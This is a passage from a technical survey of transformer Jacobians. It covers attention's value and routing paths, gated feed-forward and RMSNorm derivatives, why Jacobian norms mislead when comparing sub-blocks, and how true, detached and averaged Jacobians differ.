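where k̄ is the weighted average key. The sum in front of W_Q is the covariance of values and keys under the attention weights, so the query term is Cov(v, k)W_Q/√d_h. It is large when tokens with different keys also have different values. For the current token, the routing path consists of this query term and the key term from the previous formula.

In the two-token example at x = 1, the covariance is −0.206. Suppose the query rises one for one with the current token's hidden state, and the current token's key and value depend on its hidden state in the same way as the earlier token's. The value path is then 0.75, the key term is +0.206 and the query term is −0.206. The two routing terms cancel, so here the value path alone equals the full derivative. A small routing path can therefore mean either that the weights barely respond or that two strong responses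 offset each other.

Do and Thai show that the query term can produce no more independent output changes than there are independent differences among the attended tokens. A head that attends to five tokens has at most four, however large the model. They also bound the term's size by

½ × ‖W_VO‖ × ‖W_QK‖ × D² × (1 − Σₘ pₘ²)

Here W_VO combines the value and output matrices, W_QK combines the query and key matrices with the factor 1/√d_h, and D is the largest distance between any two attended tokens. The last factor is zero when one token receives all the attention. *Echo* (2026) analyzes the same derivative and reaches the same conclusion about concentrated attention, explaining the weak response to the query by the covariance factor of the softmax.

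This makes the routing path a poor guide to how much it matters which token a head attends to. If a head always gives nearly all its attention to the one relevant name in a passage, small changes to the query barely change the weights, so the Jacobian contains little except the value path. Attending to that name may still be the most useful thing the head does, and a researcher would have to change the text or patch the query to find out.

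When a token is prevented from attending to itself, the query still depends on that token, and the covariance in the query term is taken over the other positions the head attends to. The formula therefore does not support Hankemeier and Schilling's suggestion, from their work on attention in traffic forecasting, that this restriction suppresses the query term.

Many models use rotary position embeddings, which rotate queries and keys by an angle that depends on position. The covariance formula still holds if we use the rotated keys and apply the current position's rotation after W_Q. But as Do and Thai point out, a single matrix can no longer represent the query-key comparison for every pair of positions.

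### Why a one-token input hides routing

With a single token in the context, the softmax has only one score, so p = 1 and a = v. The factor v − a in the key term is zero, and so is the covariance in the query term, because there is only one value vector. The head's output is W_V x, a fixed linear function of the normalised input.

That result does not depend on the queries or keys, so replacing W_Q and W_K with random numbers would not change the Jacobian. A Jacobian computed on a one-token input therefore cannot show what attention does between tokens, which is its main purpose. The feed-forward network remains fully nonlinear on the same input, so comparing the two sub-blocks would make attention look like a simple linear step in any model, trained or not.

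The same thing happens at the first position of every text, because the first token in a decoder-only model can attend only to itself. For short texts, this position can make up a noticeable share of an average over positions.

If a model's only position information comes from rotary embeddings, the routing path is zero in every layer for a prompt that consists entirely of one repeated token, regardless of the prompt's length. Every position starts with the same vector, so each head averages identical values and produces the same output at every position, whatever its attention weights. The feed-forward network then applies the same function to identical vectors, so the positions remain identical through all layers. A different token at the start, such as a beginning-of-text marker, breaks this symmetry.

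### When freezing the weights is reasonable

The justification for using the value path alone is strongest at random starting weights. Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, argues that the routing path vanishes in this setting as the key dimension grows. The attention scores approach zero, so the attention weights become nearly uniform, and each routing term has an extra factor proportional to 1/√d_h. The paper uses only the value path and the residual stream to predict how strongly each input position affects the last one. The prediction had a rank correlation of 0.99 with gradients measured in an untrained 24-layer Qwen2 model.

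That result concerns the ordering of positions and comes from the gradient of the sum of all logits, not the full Jacobian. It still suggests that the value path is a good baseline for an untrained model. Chowdhury expects training to change this, since a trained model can use the routing path to direct attention based on content.

*AlphaToken* (2026), a method for valuing individual response tokens in post-training, uses the value path as an approximation in models that have already learned to route. It justifies this by the factor 1/√d_h in the routing path. That factor alone does not make the routing path small, because the scores contain the same factor. A trained model can have queries and keys large enough to offset it, and needs them to concentrate attention on a few tokens. In the two-token example, the slope of −ln 3 already includes the factor, and the routing path still cancels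 most of the value path.

Do and Thai tested how much routing can change the response in four pretrained models (GPT-2 Medium, Qwen2.5-0.5B, Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-2-2B). They looked for directions in which a small change shrinks when attention weights stay fixed but grows when the weights respond, with the residual stream included in both cases. They found them in all four models, at all seven depths they examined. At one point in layer 23 of GPT-2 Medium, every direction in a 47-dimensional subspace behaved this way. When they made small changes to the actual hidden state, the results agreed with the Jacobian's prediction for every direction they tested.

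In most of the sampled reversing directions, the query term alone was enough to cause the reversal. Others needed the key and query terms together, including a direction in layer 23 of GPT-2 Medium that the value path shrank severely. In other directions, either term alone would have caused growth, but the two together did not because they opposed each other.

Such reversals may be rare among changes that occur in practice. A blind random search in GPT-2 Medium found none in its allotted trials, and the comparison across models used only two prompts per model and 64 randomly chosen dimensions at a time. The results show that holding attention weights fixed can lead to the wrong conclusion about whether a change grows, but they don't show how often this happens on ordinary text.

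### Bounding the response

Because the formula for an earlier token is exact, it also gives an upper bound on a head's response. Khemais bounds the spectral norm by adding the norms of the two paths:

‖∂a/∂xⱼ‖ ≤ pⱼ‖W_V‖ + pⱼ‖vⱼ − a‖ × ‖W_K‖ × ‖q‖/√d_h

This bound requires the attention weights, values and query from a particular run of the model. A second version uses the weight matrices, the normalisation scale and pⱼ. Normalisation limits the length of each input vector, which limits the length of the query and the gap between values. Without that limit there would be no finite bound of this kind, because a longer query can always make the scores more sensitive to a change in a key.

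Khemais checked both versions of the bound on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, using six heads in layers 1 to 28 and two earlier positions for each head. At each of these 12 sites, Khemais applied 24 small random changes and measured the response. Both bounds held at every site. The version with the actual activations was 12 to 111 times larger than the measured response, with a median of 71. The weight-only version was looser by four to six orders of magnitude and, at worst, 4.2 million times too large.

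Some of the slack in the tighter bound probably comes from the measurement. The model's hidden states have 1,536 entries, so a random direction typically has only about 1/39 of its length along any given direction. The routing path responds to only one direction, so 24 random changes will usually miss most of its response. For the same reason, the lack of violations is weak evidence that the bound is close to the true maximum. It is better evidence that the algebra has no gross error, which is how Khemais presents such tests.

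The bound also replaces the length of W_Kᵀq with the product of the norms of W_K and q, which can be much larger. When the activations are available, we can compare the two paths in a real model without this bound, because the routing path's matrix has rank one and its spectral norm is exactly pⱼ‖vⱼ − a‖ × ‖W_Kᵀq‖/√d_h. The weight-only bound is a guarantee that holds across inputs, but it is too loose to serve as an estimate because it assumes that every vector has its greatest possible length and points in the worst direction.

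Even exact norms can mislead, because they don't show whether the paths reinforce or oppose each other. In the two-token example at x = 1, the norms are 0.25 for content and 0.206 for routing, so routing accounts for about 45% of their sum. The actual response is only 0.044 because the two paths have opposite signs and mostly cancel.

### Estimating the Jacobian from attention weights

Computing a whole model's Jacobian takes a lot of compute, while attention weights are available from an ordinary forward pass. Maiorca, Nelson and Locatello (2026), in *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models*, tested whether attention could substitute for the Jacobian. For each input token, they multiplied the attention weight it received from each head by the norm of what the head writes from that token. They averaged this product over output positions and summed it over heads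 to get the token's marginal attention.

They compared it with a similar summary of the Jacobian from input embeddings to output logits. For each input token, this summary adds up the Frobenius norms of the token's effects on the logits at its own position and all later ones. The Jacobian covers the whole model, including the feed-forward networks and all paths across layers. They estimated it with random probes on a sample of output positions.

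In Qwen2.5-0.5B, the two rankings of tokens had an average correlation of 0.635 over 85 documents, after removing the effect of token position. Using attention weights alone, without accounting for how much each head writes, lowered the correlation to 0.534. When the attention and Jacobian came from different documents, it was 0.022. Marginal attention therefore helps identify which tokens the model is sensitive to, but it would often put two tokens in the wrong order. It also doesn't give the direction or sign of the response.

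Maiorca and colleagues explain the link by holding attention weights fixed in a single attention layer. Each head's Jacobian is then its attention weight times a fixed matrix, the value path. Marginal attention sums the sizes of the heads' contributions, while the Jacobian sums the contributions before their combined size is measured. The two can rank tokens similarly if the heads' contributions do not systematically cancel and the token's own vector is a typical direction for the heads' matrices.

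To test for cancellation, they divided the norm of the heads' summed contributions by the norm the sum would have if the contributions were orthogonal. Two matrices are orthogonal here if the products of their corresponding entries sum to zero. A ratio of 1 means the heads behave as if they were orthogonal, and a lower ratio means they partly cancel.

| Model | Value path only | With key term | With key and query terms |
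|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M, random weights | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Pythia-410M, trained | 0.974 | 0.986 | 0.986 |
| OPT-1.3B | 0.959 | 0.997 | 0.997 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.915 | 0.930 | 0.935 |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 0.834 | 0.852 | 0.858 |

The heads are nearly orthogonal in most of these models, with the most cancellation in TinyLlama. They are almost perfectly orthogonal in the untrained Pythia model, so pretraining does not create this property. Large random matrices are nearly orthogonal by default, and training moves the heads slightly away from that. Near-orthogonality therefore does not mean that each head has a distinct function, because it is present before the heads have learned any.

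Even when contributions are orthogonal, their combined norm is smaller than the sum of their separate norms. Two perpendicular steps of length 1, for example, end only about 1.4 from the start. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, the combined norm of the value paths was 0.387 times the sum, so adding the heads' norms separately overstates the size of attention's response by a factor of about 2.6. But it barely changes the order of the tokens (the rank correlation between the two ways of adding is 0.978), so cancellation between heads within a layer is unlikely to explain why marginal attention reaches only 0.635 against the full Jacobian. Frozen weights, feed-forward networks and paths through several layers are more plausible reasons.

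The same measurements roughly indicate how much the key term matters. The norm expected from orthogonal heads, as a fraction of the sum of their norms, depends only on how unevenly the response is spread across heads. In the untrained Pythia model, adding the key term left this fraction at 0.262, which fits Chowdhury's argument that routing is negligible at the start of training. In the trained model it rose from 0.392 to 0.454, and in OPT-1.3B from 0.295 to 0.459, so the key term made a few heads much more dominant. In Qwen2.5-0.5B it rose only from 0.423 to 0.425. The direct comparison with the full Jacobian used Qwen, the trained model in which the key term changed this fraction least, so marginal attention may be a worse substitute in a model like OPT.

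The argument is weaker across several layers. A change can pass from one token to another and then to a third, and Maiorca and colleagues can ignore such paths only if they assume that attention is spread evenly over tokens. They acknowledge that this is impossible in a decoder-only model, where more later positions can attend to early tokens. They also estimate that two-step paths would be weak if the heads' matrices were randomly oriented relative to each other, but the matrices of trained heads that work together are not.

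Another of their experiments suggests that attention and the Jacobian agree partly because both reflect the text. Mamba models don't use attention, yet token rankings from the Jacobians of four Mamba models correlated at 0.42 to 0.47 with the average attention ranking of 67 other models, nearly all transformers. For the Jacobian of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a transformer, the correlation was 0.50. Some tokens evidently matter more than others for predicting what follows, whatever mechanism a model uses. A correlation between attention weights and a transformer's Jacobian is therefore weak evidence that the sensitivity it measures passes through those weights.

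## The feed-forward Jacobian, normalisation and comparing sizes

The feed-forward network has a simpler Jacobian than attention because it works on one position at a time. Both sub-blocks normalise their input, which makes their Jacobians smaller as the residual stream grows. A sub-block with a larger Jacobian isn't necessarily more important, because the difference can come from the size of the hidden state, the length of the text or the units of measurement.

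### The two terms of a gated network

Many recent models use a gated feed-forward network. From the normalised vector z at one position, it computes

W_down(SiLU(W_gate z) ⊙ (W_up z))

Here ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry, and SiLU is a smooth function that is close to zero for very negative inputs and close to its input for large positive ones. Each neuron's activation is the product of a gate, computed with W_gate, and a content value, computed with W_up. A small change in z changes both factors, so the product rule gives a Jacobian with two terms:

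W_down[diag(s)W_up + diag(d)W_gate]

s = SiLU(W_gate z)

d = (W_up z) ⊙ SiLU′(W_gate z)

Here diag(s) is the matrix with the entries of s on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The first term comes from changing the content with the gate fixed, and the second from changing the gate with the content fixed. Freezing the gate would keep only the first term, much as freezing attention weights keeps only the value path.

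Suppose a neuron's gate input is 0 and its content value is 4. SiLU is 0 at 0 and has a slope of 0.5 there, so s is 0 and d is 2. The neuron contributes nothing to the output, but small changes in its gate input still change its activation. Raising the gate input to 0.1 raises the activation to 0.21, close to the 0.2 that the second term gives.

This formula depends on z at only one position. For a text of T tokens, with n numbers in each hidden state, the Jacobian therefore has T blocks of size n × n along the diagonal and zeros everywhere else. At 1,000 tokens, 99.9% of the entries are zero whatever the weights are. The Jacobian's singular values are those of its blocks, so its spectral norm for the whole text is the largest spectral norm at any one position.

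### Normalisation removes one direction and rescales the rest

RMSNorm, the most common normalisation in recent models, divides a vector x by its root mean square r and multiplies each entry by a learned gain. Let G be the diagonal matrix of gains. The output is Gx/r, with

r = √(‖x‖²/n + ε)

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. A small change u alters the output directly, by Gu/r, and also alters r, by x·u/(nr). Combining the two gives the exact Jacobian, which *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks* (2026) states in the same form:

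G/r − Gxxᵀ/(nr³)

If we ignore ε, then nr² = ‖x‖² and the Jacobian becomes

(1/r) G(I − x̂x̂ᵀ)

where x̂ is x scaled to length 1. The bracket is a projection that removes the part of a change that points along x, the radial direction. This makes sense because lengthening x without turning it leaves the normalised vector the same. The radial change isn't lost to the layer, since the residual stream still carries it forward.

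The factor 1/r affects every other direction. Suppose x = (3, 4) with gains of 1, so r is about 3.54. A step of length 0.1 at right angles to x changes the normalised vector by about 0.028. For x = (30, 40), the same step changes it by about 0.0028. The normalised vector is identical in both cases, so the sub-block adds exactly the same output, but its Jacobian is ten times smaller for the larger x. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) describes how the size of the residual stream has little effect on the forward computation but a large effect on derivatives.

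The feed-forward term F in the four-term split includes the normalisation, so it is the gated network's Jacobian multiplied by the normalisation's Jacobian. The attention term A contains a similar factor, with r taken at the position whose hidden state changes.

### A growing stream makes later layers look less sensitive

In *Transforming Rank*, Everett (2026) works out how this factor changes with depth in networks made only of feed-forward blocks with random weights. Each block adds an output of roughly fixed size, nearly perpendicular to the stream, so the stream's norm grows with the square root of the number of layers. The block's Jacobian shrinks relative to the identity by the same square root. Layer 64 would have about a quarter of the relative sensitivity of layer 4, although the two blocks are statistically the same. Everett also checked the assumptions behind the argument on GPT-2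 Small and Medium, before and after training.

In networks that normalise after each addition, Everett split the loss of effective rank (a measure of how many directions a Jacobian keeps) between the projection and the rescaling. The rescaling accounted for essentially all of the loss, and the projection for at most 0.4% of the full rank.

In a trained model, the weights can partly offset the growth. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, measured Llama 3.1 70B on ten school mathematics problems and found that the stream grew faster than the sub-blocks' outputs. The outputs' size relative to the stream dropped sharply around the middle of the model, most of all for attention, and rose again in the last few layers. These output sizes measure the sub-blocks' contributions, not their sensitivity.

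The gains can also offset the growth in r. *LayerRoPE* (Srivastava and Kanan, 2026) found that the gains increase with depth across 16 pretrained models, more clearly in the normalisation before the feed-forward network than in the one before attention. The relevant factor is therefore the gain divided by r, which may change with depth differently for each sub-block. Including the gains still does not determine the Jacobian's size, because doubling a gain and halving the weights applied to its output leaves the function unchanged.

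Within one layer, r is often similar for the two sub-blocks, since their inputs differ only by attention's output. The ratio of F to A at the same position then changes little as the stream grows. But the interaction term FA contains the factor 1/r twice. If r doubles and the sub-blocks are otherwise unchanged, A and F halve but FA falls to a quarter. A split could therefore show less interaction between attention and the feed-forward network in later layers simply because the stream has grown.

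### Measured sizes in two language models

Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026), in *Chaos in reason*, measured both sub-blocks as part of a study of whether language models behave like chaotic systems, in which tiny differences grow. They mainly used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a fine-tuned model with 28 layers and hidden states of 1,536 numbers. They repeated the Jacobian measurements on Phi-4-mini-instruct, which is also fine-tuned and has 3.8 billion parameters, and report qualitatively identical results.

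The feed-forward network's exact Jacobian, computed at each token by automatic differentiation, had a spectral norm above 1 in every layer, and this norm increased towards the end of the model. The Jacobian's squared Frobenius norm divided by n is the average factor by which the network multiplies the squared length of a randomly oriented change to its input. This factor was above 1 in all but the first few layers, where the network amplified some directions but shrank a typical random change.

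A formula using only the sizes of the three weight matrices and the mean squares of s and d came close to the measured average. The main gap was in layers two and three, where a few outlier tokens raised the mean.

Attention connects all positions, so its Jacobian covers the whole sequence. The context length in these experiments was 3,096 tokens. Jaca and colleagues estimated the Jacobian's spectral norm by power iteration, without building the matrix. They began with a random change to the whole sequence, applied the Jacobian and then its transpose, rescaled the result to length 1, and repeated this 50 times. Repetition turns the change towards the direction that attention amplifies most. Apart from rounding, the estimate can't exceed the true norm, so an estimate above 1 means the true norm is also above 1, even if the iteration hasn't fully converged.

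They found a norm above 1 in every layer, and it grew roughly with the square root of the context length. They also measured how evenly heads spread their attention by dividing the entropy of the attention weights by its maximum value. This ratio is 0 when one token receives all the attention and 1 when all tokens receive equal attention. It ranged from 0.4 to 0.8 across heads and layers, so the attention weights could still respond to small changes. The size of that response also depends on the queries, keys and values, so it can't be calculated from the ratio alone.

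In a separate test, they slightly changed the embedding of one token and followed the effect through the layers. The change grew quickly in the first few layers, stayed about the same size through the middle layers and shrank in the last ones. In the middle layers, its size was proportional to the size of the initial change raised to the power 0.993 ± 0.007. A perfectly linear response would give a power of 1. With 0.993, an initial change ten times as large has an effect about 9.8 times as large. This is good evidence that the size of the response is close to linear for changes of this kind, even through many layers. However, the changes were very small, and below a certain size the rounding of 16-bit numbers hid the effect.

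Jaca and colleagues conclude that both sub-blocks expand changes and that normalisation counteracts this. Their formulas for the sub-blocks treat normalisation as a separate step, so the norms they report are not those of A and F in the four-term split. If a hidden state has a root mean square of 10 and the gains are 1, a feed-forward norm of 5 becomes at most 0.5 with normalisation included. The increase towards the last layers might also weaken or disappear if the stream grows over the same layers.

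### The two norms cover different things

The feed-forward norm measures how one token's output responds to a change in that token's input, while the attention norm measures how all outputs respond to a simultaneous change in all inputs. The attention norm can therefore be larger just because it covers more positions.

A simple example shows how context length affects the comparison. Suppose every position gives a weight of 0.1 to the same earlier token, and the value and output matrices preserve length. If the attention weights are held fixed, a change of length 1 in that token changes each output by 0.1. The combined change has length 1 over 100 positions and length 10 over 10,000, so it grows with the square root of the number of positions. A feed-forward norm of 2 would be larger than the attention figure for the short text and smaller for the long one, although the effect at each position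 is the same. This is only one way to get square-root growth, and Jaca and colleagues attribute theirs to the way attention couples the tokens.

To compare the sub-blocks on the same basis, a researcher could measure, through each one, how the output at a single position responds to changes in the input at that position. This would leave out what attention brings from other tokens. The researcher could instead use the whole sequence for both, taking the largest feed-forward norm over all tokens, but attention's norm may still grow with the length of the text for the reason above. Both methods are valid, but they measure different things, so a reported ratio is hard to interpret without knowing the method and the context length.

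Jaca and colleagues also limited how far back attention could reach and counted how many tokens the model generated before a small change to the prompt altered its choice of token. When each token could attend only to itself, the change never spread. They take this, and the uneven effect of longer windows, as evidence that perturbations grow through attention, but the first result would hold for any transformer by construction.

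### Directions that real inputs never take

A spectral norm reports the most amplified direction, whether or not hidden states ever vary along it. Suppose a network has two inputs, a and b, that are always equal in real data. The three functions below then give the same output on every real input:

| Function | Gradient | Norm of gradient | Change in output when both inputs rise by 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
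| (a + b)/2 | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.71 | 0.1 |
| a | (1, 0) | 1 | 0.1 |
| 10a − 9b | (10, −9) | 13.5 | 0.1 |

The third function has a norm 19 times that of the first, all of it due to changes that never occur.

Mackey, Rinderspacher and colleagues (2026), in *How to track your tangent space*, prove a general version of this. If real hidden states lie on a smooth surface with fewer dimensions than the space around it, the network's behaviour on real inputs does not determine its full Jacobian. Another smooth function can agree with the network everywhere on that surface and still have a different average Jacobian. The two averages can differ by any matrix that gives zero for every direction tangent to the surface at almost every point.

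The theorem concerns smooth functions in general, and trained networks are not a random sample of them. Mackey and colleagues find that the off-surface part of the Jacobian still carries useful information in trained language models. *Credit Assignment via Neural Manifold Noise Correlation* (2026) describes a network's response to off-surface changes as essentially undefined by training, but reports that trained Jacobians come to align with the directions in which activations vary.

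*Features that Make a Difference* (2024) found similar evidence in a language model, GPT-2. It compared how fast the loss changes along differences between real hidden states and along random directions. From layer 3 onwards, the loss changed significantly faster along the real differences. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026) also reports that sensitivity depends on direction. These results make it less likely that Jacobians mostly reflect irrelevant directions. But the experiments measured the combined response of everything after a given layer, so attention and the feed-forward network in one layer could still differ in how well they align with real variation.

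A more relevant size is the average squared response to variation that occurs in real text. For a Jacobian J and hidden states with covariance matrix Σ, this is the sum of the diagonal entries of JΣJᵀ. Directions in which hidden states never vary add nothing to the sum. The measure still relies on a linear approximation, and differences between real hidden states may be too large for that approximation to be accurate.

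### A large response can reduce the change

As the one-number example showed, the sizes of the parts need not add up to the size of the whole. For a sub-block with Jacobian J, adding the residual stream turns a change u into u + Ju, whose squared length is

‖u‖² + ‖Ju‖² + 2uᵀJu

The last term can be positive or negative. If J is −1.5 in some direction, its norm there is 1.5, but the change leaving the sub-block is half as long as the one that entered. If J is 0.5, its norm is below 1, but the change grows by half. A norm of 1 therefore does not separate sub-blocks that amplify changes from those that reduce them.

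Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) show in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* that such opposition is common. In five of seven model families, the outputs of adjacent layers pointed partly in opposite directions, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. Feed-forward outputs opposed both the attention output just before them and the previous layer's feed-forward output, while attention outputs tended to agree with each other. The pattern was absent from GPT-2 and the Phi models. It emerged during pretraining in OLMo 7B.

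They then examined the Jacobian of a whole layer's update, without the identity, in Llama 3.1 8B. They averaged this matrix with its transpose, which keeps exactly the part that determines uᵀJu. About 3,000 of the averaged matrix's 4,096 eigenvalues were negative. For pairs of layers that showed the opposition, they looked at the 50 eigenvectors along which the earlier layer's output was largest, which together accounted for at least 15% of that output's variance. The corresponding eigenvalues clustered near −1 and 0.5, while those for other pairs clustered near 0.

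Patrawala and colleagues interpret a value near −1 as a direction in which the later layer completely cancels changes. This is exact when the direction is also an eigenvector of the original Jacobian. Otherwise, the layer may move part of the change into other directions. In either case, a layer with a large Jacobian may be removing what the previous layer added. That removal may be essential to the model, but the norm alone does not distinguish it from amplification.

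### The choice of units can reverse the order

Norms also depend on how we scale the coordinates of the residual stream. Suppose a hidden state has two entries. Attention passes changes from the second entry to the first with a factor of 2, and the feed-forward network passes changes from the first to the second with a factor of 1:

```
A = | 0  2 |      F = | 0  0 |
    | 0  0 |          | 1  0 |
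```

Attention has a norm of 2 and the feed-forward network has a norm of 1. If we record the first entry at half its size, attention's norm becomes 1 and the feed-forward network's becomes 2, so the order reverses although the layer computes the same thing. In general, rescaling with a diagonal matrix S turns J into SJS⁻¹, which has the same eigenvalues but can have different singular values. If S rescales every entry by the same factor, J doesn't change. Weighting by the covariance Σ removes the dependence on input units, because Σ changes along with J, but the result still depends on the output units.

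The usual units have some basis, because RMSNorm weights all entries equally when it computes r, as Mackey and colleagues note in defence of ordinary length. But it then multiplies each entry by its own gain, so some entries affect the next sub-block much more strongly than others.

In *Analyzing Feed-Forward Blocks in Transformers through the Lens of Attention Maps*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2023) measured how feed-forward networks change the influence of each input token on each output. They studied 11 BERT and RoBERTa models, which predict masked words, and small versions of GPT-2 and OPT. They mapped token-to-token influence before and after each component, and measured the change as one minus the rank correlation between the two maps. On Wikipedia text, the feed-forward network alone produced an average change of 0.21 in BERT-base and 0.15 in GPT-2.

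Much of this change disappeared after the residual addition and the next normalisation. In most layers, the vector that bypassed the feed-forward network was more than twice as long as the network's output, so adding it back largely restored the earlier pattern of influence. Normalisation then weakened the effect further, because its gains tended to be small for the few entries where the feed-forward outputs were very large. When Kobayashi and colleagues ignored the 1% of entries with the smallest gains, the feed-forward network's own effect fell from 0.21 to 0.09 in BERT-base and from 0.15 to 0.02 in GPT-2.

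This cancellation affects later layers differently in the two models. BERT normalises the residual stream itself, so the small gains shrink those entries for everything that follows. In GPT-2, the gains shrink those entries only in the input to the next attention sub-block, and the full values remain in the stream for later layers. The measurements concern contributions to the output, not derivatives, but a Jacobian norm has the same weakness. It gives equal responses in two entries the same weight, even if the next normalisation shrinks one far more than the other. Multiplying F by the Jacobian of that normalisation would correct for this, but only for the sub-block that immediately follows it.

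## True, detached and averaged Jacobians give different answers

Researchers who linearise a transformer compute different matrices. The true Jacobian describes how the output would change if the input changed slightly. A detached Jacobian divides the current output among the inputs, and an averaged Jacobian keeps only the response that many texts share. The three can give different sizes and even different signs for a component's role, so a claim about "attention's Jacobian" is hard to interpret without knowing which one the researchers used.

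### Response to a change and share of the output

Much of a transformer's computation has the form y = M(x)x, where M(x) is a matrix that depends on the input. In attention, M(x) contains the attention weights, and in a gated feed-forward network it contains the gates. Multiplying M(x) by x gives back y exactly, so we can read off how much each entry of the input contributes to the present output. But a small change u in the input also changes M, so the true Jacobian has a second term:

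J(x)u = M(x)u + M′(x)[u]x

Here M′(x)[u] is the first-order change in M that u causes. A detached Jacobian leaves this term out and consists of M(x) alone.

Take y = SiLU(x)·x, with SiLU(x) as the gate and x as the content. At x = 1, the gate and the output are both 0.731. The detached slope, which holds the gate fixed, is also 0.731, so multiplying it by x reproduces the output. The true slope adds 0.928 for the gate's response to x, for a total of about 1.659, and multiplying it by x gives more than twice the output. But the true slope is much better at predicting changes. If x rises to 1.1, the output rises by 0.177, while the true slope predicts 0.166 and the detached slope predicts 0.073.

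The two slopes can also have opposite signs. At x = −3 the output is 0.427 and the detached slope is −0.142, which again reproduces the output when multiplied by x. The true slope is +0.122, so a small rise in x increases the output.

The true Jacobian times the input equals the output for functions whose output scales in proportion to the input. ReLU networks without bias terms have this property, so the true Jacobian also divides up their output exactly. RMSNorm's true Jacobian removes changes along the direction of the input, so multiplying it by the input gives zero. If we hold the root mean square r fixed, the Jacobian becomes G/r, which gives the whole output when multiplied by the input.

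We could make the true Jacobian match the output by adding a constant. In the SiLU example, adding it gives the tangent line at x = 1, which is 1.659x − 0.928. But the −0.928 can't be attributed to any input, so we can't use the tangent line to trace where the output came from.

### Golden's detached Jacobian

James Golden built detached Jacobians for whole language models, first in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (Golden, 2025) and then in *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (Golden, 2025). His method runs the model on a text as usual, then differentiates the output with respect to the input embeddings while treating certain intermediate values as constants. This changes the derivative but not the output.

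In normalisation, Golden holds the denominator fixed and lets the numerator vary. In attention, the softmax weights stay fixed and the values vary. In Llama 3's gated feed-forward network, the whole gate SiLU(W_gate z) stays fixed and the content W_up z varies. For an activation function without separate content, such as GELU, Golden writes the function as its input times a nonlinear factor and holds that factor fixed.

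With all of these frozen, the output is a sum with one matrix for each input token:

y = Σᵢ Jᵢ⁺xᵢ

Here xᵢ is the embedding of token i and Jᵢ⁺ is its detached Jacobian. Each Jacobian depends on the entire text, because the text determines the frozen values, but multiplies only its own token's embedding. The method needs linear layers without constant terms, which many open models have.

Golden tested the sum on Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 models with up to 14 billion parameters. In double precision, the reconstruction error was less than 10⁻¹³ of the size of the output. The earlier paper reports relative errors of about 10⁻⁶ with 32-bit numbers and 10⁻³ with 16-bit numbers, so the error appears to be rounding. The true Jacobian's reconstruction was far from the output. The calculation is fairly fast for short texts, taking about 10 seconds for eight tokens with Llama 3.2 3B and 20 seconds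 with Qwen 3 14B.

The detached Jacobian therefore contains only attention's value path and the feed-forward network's response to changing content. The interaction term remains after freezing. If A⁺ and F⁺ are the detached Jacobians of the two sub-blocks, one layer's output is (I + F⁺)(I + A⁺)x, which includes the interaction term F⁺A⁺x. This term is what the feed-forward network computes from the content that attention has just added, and we still have to decide which sub-block to credit for it.

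The earlier one-number layer shows how much the two splits can differ. Its input is 2, attention adds −1, and the feed-forward network adds −0.2. As multiples of what each sub-block receives, these are A⁺ = −0.5 and F⁺ = −0.2. (Attention's formula in that example includes a constant, which Golden's method does not allow, so here we fold it into the multiple.)

| Term | True Jacobian | Share of the output |
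|---|---|---|
| Carried forward | 1 | 2 |
| Attention | 0.5 | −1 |
| Feed-forward network | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| Interaction | −0.2 | 0.2 |
| Total | 0.9 | 0.8 |

Attention makes the layer more sensitive to its input but lowers its output. The interaction term also has opposite signs in the two columns. Both columns are correct, but someone who used the true Jacobian to explain the output would get the sign of attention's effect wrong.

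### Single layers and attention alone

The same method works for parts of a model. Golden computed detached Jacobians from the embeddings to each layer's output, from each layer's input to its output, and for the attention and feed-forward outputs before the model adds them to the residual stream.

Golden interpreted these matrices by finding the tokens whose unembedding vectors were closest to the output directions with the largest singular values. For the text "The bridge out of Marin is the", Qwen 3 14B predicts "only". The leading directions in its early layers matched unintelligible tokens. By layer 25, they matched words such as "bridge", "highway" and "exit", and in later layers "only" became prominent.

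For attention alone, the detached Jacobian shows what content each head passes on and from which positions, given the weights it assigned, but not why it assigned those weights. Consider "Alice and Bob went to the store. Bob gave a drink to", where the right continuation is "Alice". The second "Bob" helps determine which name to leave out. If that information affects only a later head's query, the detached Jacobian gives all the credit to the content the head copies from "Alice" and none to the second "Bob". Similarly, the detached Jacobian of the feed-forward network gives no credit to tokens whose only effect is to open a gate.

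Golden also found that the matrices have very low stable rank, which is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the square of the largest. A stable rank of 1 means the matrix has only one significant direction. Over 100 short phrases, the average stable rank for the first token was 1.01 in Qwen 3 4B and 1.06 in Llama 3.2 3B. For the map from the embeddings to each layer's output, the stable rank fell steadily with depth.

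Golden concludes that language models operate in extremely low-dimensional subspaces. That may be true of the computation for one text, but each text has its own matrices, and the leading directions can differ from text to text. A model could use a different direction for each text and thousands overall. We would also need the same measurement in an untrained control before attributing the low rank to pretraining.

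### What an exact reconstruction leaves open

The detached Jacobian's reconstruction error of 10⁻¹³ is good evidence that the code is correct. However, the reconstruction is an algebraic identity that holds for any weights, including random ones, so the small error is not evidence of anything the model has learned.

The reconstruction is also not unique. If a text has k tokens, we can give each token a matrix that turns its embedding into y/k. The results sum to exactly y and give every token equal credit, even though we used no information about how the model computed y.

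That construction is deliberately contrived, but we also have to choose what to freeze within a single gated neuron. Suppose the activation is SiLU(g)·c, where the gate input g and the content c come from different tokens and both equal 1. Under Golden's rule, we freeze SiLU(g) and credit the whole activation of 0.731 to c. Since SiLU(g) is g times a sigmoid, we could instead freeze the sigmoid and c, and credit the whole 0.731 to g. Both rules are exact. The true derivatives are 0.731 for c and 0.928 for g, so the activation responds to both, and more strongly to g, which gets no credit under Golden's rule.

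A causal account would also have to predict what happens when something changes. Golden states that the detached Jacobian is accurate only at the input where it was computed and would be extremely different at a nearby input.

A reasonable reply is that Golden's matrices, unlike the equal-credit ones, follow the model's own operations and use weights and gates that the model computed. Golden also argues that accuracy at nearby inputs matters less for language models, because their inputs are always embeddings of actual tokens, never points between them.

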